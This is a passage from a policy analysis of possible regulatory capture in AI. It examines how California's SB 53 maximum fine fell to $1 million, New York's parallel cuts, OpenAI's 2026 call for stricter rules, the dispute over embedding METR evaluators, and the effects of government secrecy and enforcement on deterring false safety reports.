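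Birhane and colleagues count ordinary acts, such as hyping a product or complaining about unfair rules, as "capture mechanisms", but a company can do either and still fail to persuade regulators. They acknowledge that their results don't show any effect on regulatory outcomes, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. Their data support the narrower claim that companies use many tactics and that officials often repeat the industry's arguments.

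The finding on existing law is more relevant to enforcement, because a company that repeatedly breaks rules presumably expects to escape punishment. But those cases concerned antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, so they may be weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a false claim about biological weapons.

Neither study traces a rule from a company's request to the final text, so neither can show that influence changed an outcome. To show that, a researcher would need to know what officials would have done without the pressure.

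One theory of influence that is easier to test is that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests related to AI and found the opposite. For comments of the same length, civil society groups, universities, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources, so companies may leave the legal argument to the groups that represent them.

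Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. But companies can also influence regulators in private meetings, which leave no citations to count. Tran and colleagues also describe Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule in court. A company's name in the explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company influenced the rule.

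### How California's maximum fine fell to $1 million

The penalty in SB 53 changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The July 2025 version left the amount blank, and a committee planned to set it by amendment, according to Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* places a $10 million maximum in the "original draft", but that figure more likely came from the committee amendments. By 11 September the maximum was $1 million.

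In a September analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cut among 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". This is the best evidence of the reason for the cut, and much stronger than the timing alone. But the staff gave the same reason for all 13 changes and didn't name anyone who had objected to the $10 million.

| Participant | What it is known to have wanted | What happened |
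|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association | Smaller penalties for paperwork errors, and at least 60 days to fix a violation | The maximum stayed at $1 million, with no such period |
| Chamber of Progress | A clearer definition of catastrophic risk and less detailed reporting | Legislators narrowed the definition and simplified the reports |
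| OpenAI | Credit under state law for following federal or international frameworks | The state may recognise federal rules that are at least as strict |
| Anthropic | Passage of the bill, on which it gave technical help | The bill passed |
| The governor's office | Its requests are not public, though it took part in the talks | Unknown |

The three trade groups in the first row complained that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was "excessive". They wrote this after the cut, so their letter shows that they wanted lower penalties, but not that they brought about the cut. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes objections from the Chamber of Progress, but none of those mention the size of the fine.

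Participants in the talks have described them only in general terms. At the 11 September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations over "good faith concerns". When San Francisco Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

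Industry opposition therefore probably contributed to the smaller fine, but nobody has shown which company or group asked for it. Establishing capture also requires evidence that the change harmed the public. A higher fine would have deterred only slightly more misreporting. If a misreport is worth $100 million and the developer keeps that money, neither a $1 million nor a $10 million fine deters it, even when detection is certain. If the developer loses the $100 million when caught, the $10 million fine deters the misreport once detection is 91% likely, and the $1 million fine once it is 99% likely.

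The compromise also has an innocent explanation. The governor had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, and passing a law with a small fine may be better for the public than having a bill with a large fine vetoed. We don't know whether he would have vetoed SB 53 over the fine. The evidence supports a finding of probable industry influence, but not of capture.

Three of the other 12 changes lower q and may have weakened deterrence more than the smaller fine did. Legislators cut the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and added the exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors, leaving outside testers and auditors uncovered.

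The July version also treated a loss of control as a reportable incident if it damaged "rights in money or property", whereas the final law requires death or bodily injury. If Hugging Face spent money cleaning up after the breach, OpenAI might have had to report it under the July wording. A California official has said the breach did not meet the final law's threshold.

Companies' influence is easier to establish for SB 1047. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's* quotes Wiener saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" proposed by Anthropic. One change to the bill replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, which reduced F for individuals who sign false statements. Wiener's remark doesn't establish who wanted that change, and it never took effect because the bill was vetoed.

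New York's maximum fines fell as far as California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments that brought the law closer to California's have since reduced them to $1 million and $3 million. States can copy a concession made in another state even if nobody lobbies for it again.

### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

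In August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted monitoring of models in training and testing, and tougher cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

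This could be a sincere response to a frightening incident, but it could also be good business, because a company that has already paid for a safeguard loses little when the law requires it, while its competitors face a new expense. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this motive in 2024. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors but might also be necessary. OpenAI itself had told the governor in 2025 that compliance costs are harder on smaller companies: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

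Some people who warn of capture in AI fear that developers will obtain weak rules or lenient enforcement, while others fear that the largest developers will obtain strict rules that keep out competitors. A false safety report is more likely to go unpunished in the first case. In the second, punishment may be frequent but fall mainly on small companies.

The experts in the 2024 interviews were much more worried about weak rules than about companies using AI policy to limit competition. Only three discussed the latter, and two of those doubted it was happening. One reasoned that AI developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, which no longer holds because the leading developers now earn billions of dollars. The other thought that regulatory costs hardly matter when a single training run costs billions, which is still a good argument for frontier developers.

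SB 53 is poorly suited to excluding small rivals. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law would cover. Smaller developers of frontier models have to publish little more than basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. The three trade groups complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers, which can also build dangerous models. They may have wanted to burden smaller rivals, but their argument is reasonable, and the governor's expert group had made a similar one.

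OpenAI's request does not meet the definition of capture, because it is not yet policy and it asked for more oversight of a danger that OpenAI's own models had just demonstrated. If California adopted the request, a monitoring rule that applied only to the largest developers would be hard to describe as protecting them from competition. A rule that required every startup to buy an expensive system, whatever its models could do, would be much more suspicious.

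### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. David Sacks, a technology investor who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, called this a bid for regulatory capture and said METR was not independent.

Whether METR is independent depends on the definition. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but an evaluator working inside a company needs that company's permission, so it would not count as a third party under the California report's strict definition. Sacks has a point if independence means having no ties at all.

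METR is more independent if independence means that a developer can't control the conclusions, because it can publish its findings on Anthropic without approval, apart from narrow redactions. But its worry about future invitations after the Hugging Face investigation suggests that it depends on developers' goodwill, even if it doesn't depend on their money.

The charge of capture is weaker, because the proposal has not changed policy anywhere. It could become capture if a law let Anthropic choose a sympathetic evaluator while its rivals had to accept a hostile one, or if only a few organisations close to the leading developers could qualify as evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would remove most of the first risk but not the second.

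Amodei and Sacks both have interests in the outcome. Amodei runs a company that METR evaluates, and Sacks has spent his career investing in technology companies, many of which would prefer lighter regulation. Wei and colleagues question whether some accusations of capture are sincere when the accusers stand to gain from them. The same suspicion should apply to a developer that recommends its own examiner. Neither man's interests settle whether embedded evaluators would make safety reports more honest.

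### When governments act against developers

Recent government actions are evidence against the view that the largest developers control their regulators. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

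Of these, the forced withdrawal is the strongest evidence against general leniency, because it did real harm to a leading developer. It is weaker evidence of impartiality, since it affected one company, and a government that wanted to help Anthropic's rivals might have done the same. It also concerned the models' security rather than the honesty of a report, and a regulator could be strict about security but still excuse a misleading risk rating.

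The subpoenas are harder to explain as a favour to one developer, because both OpenAI and Anthropic received them. They could also raise q by giving investigators internal documents to compare with public claims. But a subpoena is not a penalty, so the inquiry is better evidence of the commission's willingness to investigate than of e.

A regulator that favours the industry may still open an inquiry after a public scandal, because doing nothing would be embarrassing. An inquiry is therefore only limited evidence that a regulator is independent. As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator is equally likely to be independent or captured. After a serious incident, an independent regulator would open an inquiry 90% of the time, and a captured one 45% of the time. Seeing an inquiry should then raise the estimated probability that the regulator is independent from 50% to 67%. If an independent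 regulator would go on to impose a large fine 60% of the time and a captured one only 5% of the time, seeing the fine as well should raise the estimate to 96%.

The European inquiries are useful as evidence because the Commission doesn't answer to the White House, so American politics can't easily explain them. Its officials have also had plenty of contact with the industry. An expert told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior Commission figures held in 2023 were with industry. Others described attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced ones. If the Commission does investigate, it will show that frequent contact with industry doesn't always prevent scrutiny. Whether it fines anyone will be a much better test of industry influence, but it has had the power to do so only since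 August.

These actions are evidence against the claim that the largest developers have captured AI oversight as a whole, but they don't rule out capture of a particular rule or office. A company could get one legislature to define reportable incidents narrowly while facing an aggressive investigation elsewhere.

### What outsiders cannot see

The US government's testing of advanced models before release is the hardest case to judge. The White House planned to show its framework only to participating companies, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the public can't know what a developer must do to pass, or what happens if it fails.

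Secrecy prevents outsiders from estimating the enforcement probability, e, because they can see some penalties but not the cases that ended without one. Suppose one regulator proves two misreports and punishes both, while another proves 20 and punishes two. The first has an e of 100% and the second 10%, but the public sees two penalties from each. If the regulators also settle cases in private, the public may not see even those penalties.

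A secret standard, known only to the government and the companies, also keeps critics from showing that officials departed from it. Even an honest regulator can't prove that it treated everyone alike.

Political control makes the evidence even harder to interpret. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress designed to be bipartisan and somewhat insulated from the president. The administration has also dropped or halted hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing, according to research by the advocacy group Public Citizen that Birhane and colleagues cite. When a president can direct an agency, it may investigate a company aggressively because of a political quarrel, or drop a case out of a sincere belief that regulation would help China win a race in AI.

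Carpenter and Moss would count the second case as capture only if the industry had worked to produce that belief or to exploit it. Lobbyists do promote the belief. One expert in the 2024 interviews described companies telling officials that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China. But politicians can also come to this view on their own. Similarly, the reported order to pause public reports from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation made oversight less visible, but no public evidence shows that a developer asked for it.

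The evidence does not show whether the federal testing programme is captured or independent. The government could reduce this uncertainty without publishing any dangerous tests. Each year it could release the number of models it tested, how many failed, how many false reports it proved and what it did about each. Outsiders could then calculate e and ask developers and officials about the cases that ended without a penalty.
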